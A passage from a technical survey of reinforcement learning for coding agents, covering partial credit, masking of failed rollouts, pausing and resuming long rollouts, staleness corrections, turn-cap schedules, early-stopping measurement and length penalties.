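How much this matters depends on how often it happens, and nobody has published a count. Song and colleagues reward an agent only if the final repository passes both the issue's tests and the existing tests, so an agent that kept making random edits would lose the reward if it broke anything those tests cover. A developer could measure the problem by testing a snapshot of the repository after each turn. If the patch first passes on turn 40, for example, and only test files change afterwards, the agent was checking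 its work. If the agent keeps changing unrelated source files, Together AI's description fits better.

Partial credit might also encourage an agent to keep working until the cap, if the credit times its chance of passing there exceeds its chance of passing now. With half credit, an agent whose patch has a 60% chance of passing should always submit, because even a guaranteed fix at the cap would earn only 0.5. With a credit of 0.8, it should keep working if it can raise that chance above 75% by the cap. It would do even better to submit just before the cap for full credit, but it has to know where the cap is. Song and colleagues make this possible by sending the agent a budget notice after every turn.

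The results so far favour giving unsubmitted work a reduced reward rather than none. Three projects gave partial credit to coding agents, and none reports the collapse that Together AI feared. The collapses in *Maco-RL* were on office tasks, where cut-off rollouts earn nothing. Together AI's own experiment probably gave full credit to unsubmitted patches, so it doesn't show that half credit would have caused the same trouble.

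The best fraction may also depend on how the agent will be used. In evaluation, Kim and colleagues test whatever patch exists when an attempt ends, even if the agent ran out of turns, and give it full credit if it passes. The lower training reward for an unsubmitted fix therefore serves only to teach the agent to finish. If a product discards unsubmitted work, a fraction closer to zero would more accurately reflect the value of such a fix.

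### Why infrastructure failures stay masked

Developers who score cut-off rollouts still mask those that end because a container failed, since the agent didn't cause the failure. Song and colleagues mask rollouts with container and server errors, and *Maco-RL* masks those in which the environment or its supporting services fail.

When a broken server causes a rollout to fail, *Maco-RL* removes that rollout from the group baseline as well as the loss, and compares each valid rollout only with the other valid ones. Masking only the loss would leave the failed rollout in the baseline as a zero, which would make the other rollouts look better than they should.

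The comparison needs at least two valid rollouts, so the system masks the whole group if it has fewer. If no valid rollouts remain in the batch, it skips the update. Song and colleagues write that they exclude failed containers from the reward computation, which suggests the same approach, but their formula also gives the rollouts in those containers a reward of zero.

Instead of shrinking the group, a system could rerun the lost attempts, which restores the full comparison but delays the batch. It could also fill the gaps with copies of valid rollouts. This keeps the batch the same size, but it counts some attempts more than once and adds no new information. If only one valid rollout remained, seven copies of it would all have the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero.

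Removing rollouts that hit infrastructure failures usually biases training less than removing cut-off rollouts, because the failures have little to do with how the agent worked. But longer rollouts have more chances to fail. If a sandbox has a 0.1% chance of failing on each turn, about 2% of 20-turn rollouts would fail, compared with about 14% of 150-turn rollouts, so masking the failures would remove long attempts more often than short ones. Failures at container startup, the kind that Song and colleagues describe, don't cause this bias because they happen before the first turn.

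Timeouts are harder to classify because a slow server can cause them, but both projects count them as overruns. On coding and terminal tasks, *Maco-RL* also lowers the time limit from 3,600 seconds to 2,400 once at least 80% of a group has finished, so that slow rollouts don't delay the rest. In a group of eight, the lower limit applies only to the last rollout. If the system scores that rollout like other timeouts, it loses a fifth of its reward even if its patch works, because the other seven finished sooner.

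## Pausing long rollouts and resuming them in later training iterations

A training system can pause a rollout that is taking too long instead of ending it, update the model on the attempts that did finish, and let the updated model continue from the same point. Such a partial rollout isn't truncated, because the model can still submit its work for the tests to score, so the system doesn't need to assign a reward to an unfinished attempt.

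Pausing also lets a developer limit how long a training iteration waits for its slowest rollouts while still giving the model plenty of time to work on each task. An ordinary cap limits both together. But the sandbox has to persist through the pause, and a single attempt ends up containing output from several versions of the model.

### From long answers to long tasks

Moonshot introduced the technique in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the report on an earlier reasoning model that it trained with a context of 128,000 tokens. Training alternates between generating responses and updating the model:

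1. Each response gets a fixed token budget for the current iteration.
2. If a response reaches the budget before it finishes, the system saves the text in a replay buffer, a store of generated attempts.
3. The trainer updates the model.
4. In the next iteration, the updated model reads the saved text and continues it.
5. This repeats until the response is complete. The trainer can then leave some of its segments out of the loss.

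The machines that generate text work independently, so some can start new, short responses while others continue long ones. The system never has to regenerate earlier segments. If a response starts repeating itself, the system ends it instead of carrying it over to a later iteration.

*Kimi K2* applies the same idea to agentic tasks, pausing the slowest ones and resuming them in the next iteration. Its training and generation software share the same processors, so generation has to stop for every update. Without partial rollouts, Moonshot would have to wait for the slowest task or discard its unfinished rollout. The system also runs many rollouts at once, so the processors can generate text for others while one waits for a virtual machine or a code interpreter.

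The token budget described earlier, with its penalty for overrunning, is a separate limit in *Kimi K2*. A task could presumably be paused several times and still exceed its budget. The paper doesn't explain how the two limits interact or what happens to the sandbox during a pause.

### Separate limits for segments and whole rollouts

A token limit per iteration isn't enough for an agent, because a tool call can take minutes and add almost no text. One agent that solves competition maths problems with Python code was therefore trained with limits on both tokens and tool calls in each segment. The scheduler keeps a pool of unfinished rollouts. In every iteration it draws tasks from this pool and from the new problems, and generates one segment for each.

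A rollout leaves the pool when the model finishes its answer or the whole attempt reaches a global limit on tokens or tool calls. Otherwise it pauses and goes back into the pool. Only rollouts that have left the pool enter the training update.

The developers raised the global limits in three stages, when more than about 10% of rollouts were hitting them, but kept the segments the same size:

| Stage | Limit for the whole rollout | Limit for one segment | Segments |
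|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,000 tokens, 48 tool calls | 24,000 tokens, 24 tool calls | 2 |
| 2 | 72,000 tokens, 72 tool calls | 24,000 tokens, 24 tool calls | 3 |
| 3 | 96,000 tokens, 96 tool calls | 24,000 tokens, 24 tool calls | 4 |

The maximum rollout length doubled, while the most that one rollout could add to an iteration stayed the same. Pausing makes high global limits practical, so fewer rollouts reach them. Rollouts that do are still truncated, so the developers still had to decide how to treat them.

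### How much waiting it saves

Suppose a system has 64 slots, each running one rollout. Sixty rollouts take 10 minutes and four take an hour. If the system waits for all of them to finish, the slots are busy for 60 × 10 + 4 × 60 = 840 of the 64 × 60 = 3,840 available slot-minutes, so they are idle 78% of the time.

If the system pauses any rollout still running after 15 minutes, it uses 60 × 10 + 4 × 15 = 660 of the 960 available minutes, and the other 31% is idle. Each of the four long rollouts needs four segments, so if the model is updated after every segment, up to four versions of it contribute to each long rollout.

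| | Wait for all | Pause after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first iteration | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Idle slot time | 78% | 31% |
| Rollouts ready for the first update | 64 | 60 |
| Model versions in a long rollout | 1 | Up to 4 |

Resumed rollouts also take up slots in later iterations. If one new rollout in sixteen is long, the 64 slots eventually hold about 54 new rollouts and 10 resumed ones. About 54 rollouts then finish every 15 minutes, or about 216 an hour, which is about 3.4 times the original 64.

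Training as a whole speeds up less than generation does, because scoring and updates also take time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for more efficient rollouts, cites measurements in which generation took from about 70% to over 90% of each training step. At 70%, making generation 3.4 times faster would make the whole step about twice as fast.

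The maths agent's developers report a speed-up of 2.2 to 2.5 times from pausing rollouts, but their times per training step fell from 2,100–2,500 seconds to 1,100–1,300, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. In a separate test, 100 training steps took 62 hours without splitting rollouts, 28 hours with two segments and 22 hours with four. With six or more segments, scheduling overhead cancelled any further gain.

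Gholipour and colleagues point out that a model's cached results for earlier text are valid only for the parameters that produced them. Part of that overhead therefore comes from the updated model having to process the saved text again before it can add to it. This is much faster than generating the text, but a model running an agent with 80,000 tokens of history has to do it each time the rollout resumes after an update.

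The system could use the remaining idle time by starting another rollout whenever a slot becomes free. But a 10-minute rollout that starts in minute 10 would still be unfinished at the 15-minute mark. More of the short rollouts would then contain text from two model versions, so using the hardware more fully would make the training data older.

### Saving the sandbox as well as the text

Resuming a response without tools requires only its saved text, but a coding agent also needs a sandbox in the state that its text describes. Halfway through fixing the DeepChem bug, for instance, the agent may have edited a source file, written a script that reproduces the error, installed a package and left a server running in the background. If the harness restores the conversation but supplies a fresh sandbox, the model will continue as if those changes were still in place.

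Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, treat a resumable point as a combination of three things:

$$P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k)$$

Here $L_k$ is the text after action $k$, $F_k$ is the file system and $R_k$ is the state of the running processes. All three have to come from the same moment. Common ways of saving work cover only part of this:

| What the system saves | Text | Files | Running processes |
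|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the rollout | Yes | No | No |
| Git repository | No | Partly | No |
| Snapshot of the container's files | No | Yes | No |
| Checkpoint of the processes | No | No | Yes |
| Joint checkpoint in *Belayer* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Git doesn't save installed packages or any files the agent never committed. Combining a file snapshot with a process checkpoint is also unsafe if the system takes them at different times, because a program may have written to a file in between.

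Zhou and colleagues designed their system to recover from crashes, but a planned pause needs the same saved state. The system takes a checkpoint after a command finishes, while the model is writing its next message and the sandbox is idle. If the checkpoint takes longer than the message, the next command has to wait, so the system estimates whether the likely benefit justifies the delay. In their tests, it recovered from sandbox failures 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than the baseline.

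A scheduler that pauses rollouts on purpose can do so while the model is writing, when no command is running in the sandbox. If the limit falls during a ten-minute build, the system has to freeze the build or delay the whole batch until the build ends.

Keeping the sandbox running avoids the checkpoint but uses memory throughout the pause. A long pause could also end the rollout in a system that releases idle sandboxes, like the one Xu and colleagues describe. A time cap also needs an explicit rule on whether paused time counts, because if it does, a rollout can time out while waiting to resume.

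Replaying the old commands in a new sandbox takes little storage but is less reliable, since a command may behave differently the second time. Restoring the joint checkpoint wouldn't undo changes made outside the container, such as a write to a remote database. Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent can't make such changes.

The maths agent largely avoids these difficulties. In its published examples, each piece of Python seems to run as a separate script that imports its libraries and defines its variables again, so the text contains nearly everything needed to resume a rollout. A coding agent that has to save and restore a whole repository may have more trouble matching the maths agent's speed-up.

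### Training on text from older models

By the time the four-segment rollout finishes, the current model has written only the last segment. The earlier segments came from versions three, two and one updates older. This staleness matters because the policy gradient assumes that the model being trained chose the actions, but an older version may have chosen a command that the current one would almost never write.

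The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each token by how much more or less likely it has become:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{v(t)}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the current model's probability for token $a_t$, and the denominator is the probability under version $v(t)$, which generated it. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a ratio of 1.5. The system has to store the original probabilities along with the text. If the trainer instead recomputes them with the latest model at the start of the update, every ratio is 1, and the trainer treats the old text as if the current model had generated it.

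PPO's clipping rule only partly contains extreme ratios, because which side it clips depends on the advantage. A stricter, two-sided rule gives a token zero weight whenever its ratio leaves the permitted range. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the two rules weight a token's gradient as follows:

| Ratio | Advantage | PPO clipping | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Negative | 1.5 | 0 |
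| 0.5 | Positive | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | Either | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous when data is stale. If a token from a failed rollout has become five times as likely since an old model wrote it, PPO lowers its probability with five times the normal weight. The two-sided rule ignores the token. This makes training safer, but it also masks tokens from the loss, mostly in old segments, where more ratios have drifted out of range.

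Weighting each token separately is an approximation. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a rollout, but over thousands of tokens the product becomes too extreme to use. For example, 10,000 ratios of 1.001 multiply to about 22,000. Separate weights keep the update manageable, but they don't account for how likely the current model is to reach each point in the rollout. The current model might search the repository differently and never open the file on which the earlier model spent thirty turns.

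Moonshot's algorithm uses no importance weights. It trains the model so that the log-ratio between its probability for a response and the older model's matches the response's reward relative to the group average. The relation it relies on holds for any response, regardless of which model generated it, so *Kimi k1.5* can justify learning from older data. However, the formula refers to a single earlier model, while a resumed response contains segments from several. Neither Kimi report's account of partial rollouts specifies which probabilities the algorithm uses for the older segments.

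*Kimi k1.5* mentions leaving segments out of the loss. Leaving out all the stale ones would remove the problem but also change what the model learns. In a one-hour attempt to fix a bug, the only segment that isn't stale might be the last 15 minutes, when the model runs the tests and submits. The model would then get credit for those steps but not for finding the bug, whereas in a short rollout it would get credit for both.

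#### Limiting how old the data can be

Developers can also limit staleness directly. A survey by Gholipour and colleagues describes systems with quite different limits. LlamaRL allows training data to be one update old, and Laminar allows up to four. VCPO reports stable training with data 128 updates old, achieved by reducing the learning rate when uneven sample weights leave less usable information in a batch. Gholipour and colleagues found no comparison of different methods at the same staleness, so these numbers don't establish a safe limit for coding agents.

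A limit of this kind can apply to each rollout or to the whole batch. Suppose a developer requires at least half of the tokens to come from the current model. In the example with 64 slots, about 51 short rollouts and three long ones finish in each later iteration. If tokens are proportional to time, the current model generated about 79% of the tokens in that batch, so the batch passes. But it generated only 25% of the tokens in each long rollout, so the same rule applied to individual rollouts would reject all three long rollouts.

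A batch can therefore meet a minimum share of fresh data through short, recent attempts, even if its long ones contain stale tokens. Those tokens still need a correction such as the two-sided rule.

Group baselines add to the age of the data because the shorter rollouts in a group have to wait for the longest one before the system can calculate the full baseline. If one rollout in sixteen is long, and long rollouts are spread randomly, about 40% of groups of eight contain at least one. A 10-minute rollout in such a group can be three updates old when it enters training, even though a single model version generated all of it. In practice, long rollouts probably cluster on hard tasks, so fewer groups would wait, but those groups would have the hardest problems.

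### How scheduling selects rollouts by length

In the 64-slot example, only short rollouts finish in the first three iterations, so the model trains on no long ones, even though they make up 6% of the rollouts started. The first long rollouts finish in the fourth iteration. From then on, long rollouts finish about as often as new long ones start, so their share of the training data recovers.

Pausing alone therefore delays learning from long rollouts but doesn't prevent it, except for rollouts still unfinished when training stops. Discarding rollouts causes the lasting bias.

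Suppose a system starts 80 rollouts, trains on the first 64 to finish and discards the rest. If one in sixteen takes an hour and the others finish sooner, all five hour-long rollouts are discarded in every iteration, so they never affect the model, even if the harness has no time cap. Gholipour and colleagues' system, APRIL, also starts extra rollouts and stops when enough have finished, but it carries the unfinished ones into later iterations, so the model can eventually train on the long ones.

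A limit on staleness can also cap rollout length. If the system drops any rollout that contains text more than two updates old, it keeps only rollouts of up to three segments. With 15-minute segments this is a 45-minute cap, although it is labelled in the configuration as a data-quality rule. The cap also depends on the hardware. If a faster cluster cuts the time between updates to 10 minutes without speeding up individual rollouts, the cap drops to 30 minutes.

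Such a cap is easy to miss because the discarded rollouts may never get a stop reason. A developer could see that nearly all the rollouts used in training finished and conclude that the limits are generous. Comparing the lengths of all the rollouts started with the lengths of those used in training would reveal the cap.

#### What the model fails to learn

Discarding long rollouts doesn't always make a model stop sooner. It removes whatever those rollouts would have taught, which depends on whether they succeeded. Take a hard bug on which four attempts give up quickly and fail, while four continue for an hour and two of them find the fix. With the reward minus the group average as the advantage, the two treatments compare as follows:

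| Rollout | All eight count | Long ones discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Long, succeeds | +0.75 | Not trained |
| Long, fails | −0.25 | Not trained |
| Short, fails | −0.25 | 0 |

Training on the full group encourages the model to persist rather than give up. Without the long rollouts, the remaining four all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the bug.

On an easier bug, the long attempts might be loops that fail while the short ones succeed. Discarding the long attempts would then remove a useful penalty, which is also why Golubev and colleagues object to masking. Song and colleagues found that success rates fell as rollouts got longer, so in many groups the long attempts may be mostly failures. But any that succeed would still be the only examples of how to complete work that takes that long.

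#### Length-aware batches

Grouping rollouts of similar length can reduce waiting without discarding anything, because a long rollout then delays only other long ones. According to Gholipour and colleagues, SortedRL and RollPacker form such batches using predicted lengths. This depends on accurate predictions, which are harder to make when an agent's delays come from slow tools.

Pausing long rollouts changes what each update contains, even if every rollout is eventually used for training. Long tasks tend to be harder, so the model may train on a batch of easy bugs, then a batch of difficult ones. SortedRL deliberately uses this ordering as a curriculum and reports improvements of 3.9–18.4% from the same amount of data. A developer who wants only the more efficient hardware use could keep lengths mixed within each update and sort rollouts only when assigning them to machines.

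### Measured effects on the model

The published comparisons mostly cover speed and final scores. Gholipour and colleagues report that APRIL increased throughput by 22.5% on average and improved quality by 2.1% on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The maths agent scored about 70% on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025 regardless of how many segments its rollouts had, so splitting a rollout between several model versions evidently did little harm in that case.

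Those scores don't show whether pausing changed how the agent worked. Two models can solve the same share of problems even if one makes twice as many tool calls, and an exam score doesn't measure how often a model gave up too early. In the maths agent's main run, the average response grew from 24,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the number of tool calls from 27 to 31. But during that run the developers also doubled the global limits and rewarded correct answers for using code, so these increases don't show that pausing made the responses longer. To measure its effect on length, they would need to compare token and tool-call counts across runs with the same global limits and rewards but different numbers of segments.

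## When models keep working and when they stop too early

Token and tool-call counts show how long an agent worked, but not whether it stopped at the right time. An agent that submits after ten turns may have fixed an easy bug or given up on a hard one. To tell which, a developer needs to know whether the submitted patch passes the tests and how further work would have changed it.

### How to measure early stopping

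Persistence means continuing to take turns that add information or improve the work. Premature completion means submitting or giving up while further work would probably have raised the chance of success. Four measurements cover both:

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Turns used | Count the turns in each rollout | Whether the turns were useful |
| Finishing rate | Count the rollouts that end by submission | Whether the agent submitted too soon |
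| Success at submission | Test each submitted patch | Whether more work would have helped |
| Success if forced to continue | Refuse the submission, allow more turns, then test again | Whether the extra work was worth its cost |

Only the last one tests for premature completion directly. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 40 of them pass. The developer restores every sandbox to its state at submission, makes the agent work for 20 more turns and tests the patches again. If the agent repairs 15 of the broken patches and breaks 3 of the working ones, 52 now pass, so it had been stopping too early on these tasks. If it repairs 4 and breaks 6, only 38 pass, so it was right to stop. The test has to include the patches that already worked, because extra turns can break them.

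Golubev and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 or 0 encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", since a wrong patch scores no worse than none. A high finishing rate can therefore be misleading, because the agent may be submitting patches with little evidence that they work.

Turn counts are easy to misread too. Song and colleagues gave two existing models a tool that jumps to a function's definition or lists the places that call it, as a code editor does. Without further training, MiniMax-M2.1 went from 82.0 turns per task to 77.0, while its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 68.4% to 70.4%. GLM-4.7 went from 97.3 turns to 94.4 and from 66.2% to 67.6%. Both models most likely took fewer turns because they needed fewer searches to find the same code, not because they had become less persistent.

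### One decision under three rewards

An agent partway through a bug fix might have a patch with a 30% chance of passing. If it keeps working, it has a 45% chance of submitting a working patch, a 20% chance of submitting a broken one and a 35% chance of hitting the cap first. Submitting now would be premature, because more work raises the chance of success from 30% to 45%. Whether training teaches the agent to keep working depends on how the system treats rollouts that hit the cap.

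If cut-off rollouts score zero, continuing earns 0.45 on average and submitting earns 0.30. With a penalty of 0.5 for hitting the cap, continuing earns only 0.45 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the system masks cut-off rollouts, what matters is the average advantage. With a group baseline of 0.40, submitting now gives 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and continuing gives

$$0.45 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times (-0.40) + 0.35 \times 0 = +0.19$$

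| Treatment of cut-off rollouts | Submit now | Keep working | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | 0.30 | 0.45 | Working |
| Penalised by 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.275 | Submitting |
| Masked, with a baseline of 0.40 | −0.10 | +0.19 | Working |

The agent learns to stop early once the penalty exceeds about 0.43, which is the 15-point gain from continuing to work divided by the 35% risk of hitting the cap. With a penalty of 0.4, it would still have learned to continue.

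Masking favours the better choice here, but it would favour continuing even if the agent were certain to hit the cap, because an advantage of zero is higher than the −0.10 for submitting. With a patch that has a 60% chance of passing, submitting has an advantage of +0.20, so the agent no longer has an incentive to run into the cap.

Over many rollouts, training makes the choice with the higher average advantage more likely in situations the model can distinguish. The model doesn't do these sums during a rollout. Its choice can depend on how close the cap is only if it can detect this, which may be hard without a budget notice.

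### What changed when Nebius doubled the turn cap

Golubev and colleagues raised the turn cap from 40 to 80 for the second stage of their training, which also lowered the penalty for each extra turn. In both stages, the length penalty started at turn 10 and grew to a full point at the cap, so each turn past the tenth reduced the reward by 1/30 of a point in the first stage and 1/70 in the second. A working patch submitted on turn 30 received a reward of 0.33 in the first stage and 0.71 in the second.

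The turn cap affects whether an agent should submit or keep working. Taking ten more turns lowered the reward by the equivalent of a 33-percentage-point drop in the chance of passing under the first stage's cap, and a 14-point drop under the second's. An agent that could raise its chance of passing by 20 points with those turns should have submitted immediately in the first stage and kept working in the second.

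The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 54.6% to 58.4%. On a fixed set of 50 problems, the agent took more steps and submitted more often, so harder problems can't explain the extra steps. The rise in submissions also makes it unlikely that the agent was just taking more steps without making progress. It seems more likely that the agent used to run out of turns and now finishes, although turns that used fewer resources could also have encouraged it to work longer.

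How much of the gain came from the turn cap is unclear, because Golubev and colleagues changed much else at the same time:

| Setting | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | 40 | 80 |
| Context | About 65,000 tokens | About 131,000 tokens |
| Training tasks | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| Tasks per iteration | 300 | 100 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Upper clipping margin | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The evaluation also used the shorter context for the first-stage model and the longer one for the second-stage model, so some of the 3.3 points may come from the extra context at test time. Testing the first-stage model with the longer context would have shown how much.

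The gain did not clearly extend to newer tasks from SWE-rebench, where the score fell from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May set and rose from 31.2% to 31.7% on the June set. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

### Starting with a low cap and raising it

A developer can also plan the increase from the start. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a schedule, ScalingInter-RL, that first allows the agent only a few turns so that it masters basic skills and easy tasks. The schedule then raises the cap in stages so that the agent can explore and attempt harder tasks. They argue that training is less likely to collapse this way than with a high cap from the beginning.

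*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents to use simulated websites with caps of 5, 10 and 20 steps. An agent trained with a low cap often stopped early in evaluation, even though it could have continued for much longer.

The likely cause is how the training data was selected. The training method had the agent imitate its own successful attempts and ignored the failures. With a cap of five steps, every success in the data has at most five steps, so the agent never sees longer attempts succeed. A low cap can apparently teach an agent to stop too early even when there is no penalty for reaching it.

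The 20-step agents learned slowly at first because it was hard to tell which of their many steps had mattered, and they recovered only after several rounds of training. The longer cap helped on content-management systems, where the agent has to explore, but made little difference on a simple discussion forum.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, compared fixed and staged caps under the same training method. They trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters for 200 steps on two benchmarks, scoring cut-off rollouts as zero. AppWorld has tasks that span nine simulated everyday apps, and BFCL tests multi-turn function calling. The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts:

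| Cap during training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% (unstable) | 64.1% |
| ScalingInter-RL, from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing*: 15, 20, 30, 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

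The better fixed turn cap depends on the tasks. On AppWorld, which needs more turns, a cap of 50 scored about ten points higher than a cap of 15. On BFCL the cap of 15 did better, so the extra turns seem to have made training harder without helping the agent solve more tasks.

ScalingInter-RL beat the better of the two fixed caps in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. The schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing* also starts low and ends at 50, but it scored below the better fixed cap in two of the four comparisons. On BFCL with the smaller model, the two schedules' scores differ by 13 points. Either the details of the schedule matter a great deal or results vary widely between runs. The table doesn't include margins of error, so we can't tell which.

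#### A cap that can also fall

Elastic Horizon, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, sets the cap from the lengths of recent successes. It keeps the lengths of the last 100 successful rollouts, finds the value $P_{90}$ that 90% of them don't exceed, adds ten turns and moves the cap a tenth of the way there at each step:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

If the cap starts at 50 and $P_{90}$ is 20, the target is 30. The cap falls to 48 after one step and to about 37 after ten.

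Elastic Horizon had the best average in every column, but Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves. They also trained the smaller model with a range of fixed caps. On AppWorld, its best-of-eight score was about 60% with a cap of 30 and about the same with higher caps up to 60. In the main comparison, on the same kind of measure, Elastic Horizon scored 56.9% and a fixed cap of 50 scored 49.2%. If these figures are comparable, a well-chosen fixed cap may do as well as the adaptive one.

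Setting the cap from successes alone could also entrench early stopping. In the example, once the cap has settled at 30, the agent can't finish a task that needs 40 turns, so that task never adds a long success that would raise $P_{90}$. The ten extra turns help only with tasks slightly beyond the agent's usual range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single cap for all tasks can leave too few turns for the hard ones.

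### Whether pacing carries over to another cap

People who download an agent may allow it more or fewer turns than it had in training. Song and colleagues tested their agent with limits from 25 to 150 turns, keeping the context at 128,000 tokens. Its score rose with the limit, began to level off beyond 125 turns, and reached 61.4% at 150. At every limit, it scored higher than the version before reinforcement learning.

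Training also capped rollouts at 150 turns, so the test covers only equal or tighter limits. The levelling off might mean that the remaining bugs are too hard for the agent, or that the agent has learned to finish shortly before turn 150, which would fit the peak in its attempts at 120 to 140 turns. A test with 250 turns could help separate these explanations, provided the context was long enough to hold that many turns.

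Some bugs take more than 25 turns to fix, so a lower score at that limit doesn't show poor pacing. A better test would run the agent on the same tasks under two conditions. In the first, the agent is told at the start that it has 25 turns. In the second, it is told it has 150, but the harness stops it without warning at turn 25 and tests whatever patch exists. If the agent solves more tasks in the first condition, it is adjusting its work to the limit.

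*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent beyond its training length. Its agent, also called Kevin, writes GPU programs that are meant to run faster than a standard implementation. It had four turns to improve each program in training and eight in the main evaluation. The comparison below keeps the total at 128 programs per task, so more turns mean fewer separate attempts. Each figure is the speed of the best program relative to the standard implementation.

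| Model | 128 attempts of 1 turn | 32 attempts of 4 turns | 16 attempts of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, trained with 4 turns | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Same base model, trained with 1 turn | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Base model, QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Kevin kept improving past the fourth turn, so its ability to use feedback carried over to longer attempts. But the harness fixed the number of turns, so Kevin had no control over when an attempt ended.

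One published attempt shows how hard that decision could be. Kevin's first program ran at 1.06 times the standard speed. The second failed to compile, the third ran at 0.61 times the standard speed, and the fourth reached 1.19. Turns five and six brought no measurable improvement. On turn seven, Kevin unrolled the program's inner loops, and the speed rose to 1.93. An agent that could choose when to submit might reasonably have stopped after turn six.

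Continuing was also safe because the evaluation counts the best program in the attempt. A coding agent usually submits the repository in its final state, so an extra turn can break a patch that already worked. The agent has to learn when to stop as well as how to improve its work. *Thinking vs. Doing* found early stopping, which suggests that knowing when to stop may depend more on the cap used in training than knowing how to improve does.

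### Training data and task difficulty also affect length

Song and colleagues trained their model to imitate example rollouts and increased the number of examples from 0 to 60,000. The model's average attempt fell from about 115 turns to 94, and its thinking tokens fell from 14,800 to 12,700, while its score rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. Because the score rose so much, the shorter attempts in this case can't be a sign that the model was stopping too early.

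The model may also have learned to submit early from the examples, none of which was longer than 100 turns. This could be one reason why it submitted earlier before reinforcement learning than after it. The effect resembles the selection effect in *Thinking vs. Doing*, except that here a filter on the examples set the limit.

Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 111 turns and the score to 61.4%. In a further round of imitation, the model learned to use the code-navigation tool, and its average dropped to 92 turns while its score stayed nearly the same, at 61.0%. Song and colleagues caution that the tool isn't the only cause, because the additional training also changed the model's behaviour.

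The choice of training tasks can change a model's score with little change in the length of its rollouts. Song and colleagues removed tasks that were always solved or always failed by the models that wrote the training examples. The model trained on the remaining tasks scored 57.8%, up from 54.2%, while its average number of turns went from 94.6 to 93.6. Reinforcement learning produced the same 3.6-point gain, but with an increase in persistence.

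Task difficulty also distorts comparisons between short and long attempts. An agent might solve 80% of easy bugs in 20 turns and 30% of hard bugs in 100 turns. Its long attempts succeed less often, but they are also on harder bugs. If it would have solved only 5% of the hard bugs by stopping at turn 20, the extra 80 turns raised its success rate on them from 5% to 30%. The falling success rates that Song and colleagues observed in long rollouts are therefore not evidence that the agent should have submitted earlier. Such evidence would have to come from comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same task, ideally from the same point in the rollout.

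### Pressure to write less

Some rewards penalize long responses rather than extra turns. Baronio and colleagues added the length penalty from *Kimi k1.5* to their reward in a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, which was smaller than Kevin's base model. After ten training steps, the model had stopped writing out its reasoning. Its reward also collapsed, and they left the penalty out of Kevin.

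GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. When every attempt at a hard task fails, length can be the only thing that makes the rewards differ. If four failed attempts have penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. Penalties ten times as large would give the same advantages. So even a tiny length penalty can push strongly towards short answers if it applies to failed attempts.

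Moonshot's token budgets for Kimi K2.5 avoid this case because they affect only correct responses to problems the model already solves fairly reliably. The model could still learn to skip a check that matters only occasionally.

In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) train small coding agents, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on bug-fixing tasks and penalise length separately for each turn. The length penalty reaches 0.5 when a message exceeds 2,048 tokens, and a tool error also carries a penalty of 0.5, but they cap the total at 0.25 per turn. They subtract this total from the advantage of that turn's tokens only. For example, in a successful rollout with an advantage of +0.6, the tokens of an overlong turn would get +0.35 before normalisation, while the other turns would keep +0.6.

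The agent can therefore learn that one message was too long without learning that the whole attempt was bad. The last turn is exempt from the length penalty, so the agent can still think at length before it finishes. Both models reached higher training success with the full method than with the baselines. But the method also changed how training estimates and normalises advantages, and training success doesn't show whether the agents stopped earlier.

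This penalty should affect persistence differently from a penalty per turn. An agent that needs 4,000 tokens of reasoning can avoid it by spreading them over two turns, perhaps with a test in between. DeepSWE moved towards more and shorter steps without this kind of penalty. Under Golubev and colleagues' turn penalty, the same agent would do better to put all its reasoning into one message and skip the test.

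## Endless tool loops

An agent may run the same command again and again, getting the same output each time, until a cap stops it. How training treats these cut-off rollouts affects whether it discourages the behavior.

### What counts as a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a loop by comparing each step with all earlier ones. If $a_t$ is the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ is its result, the step's signature is

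$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t),\, o_t)$$

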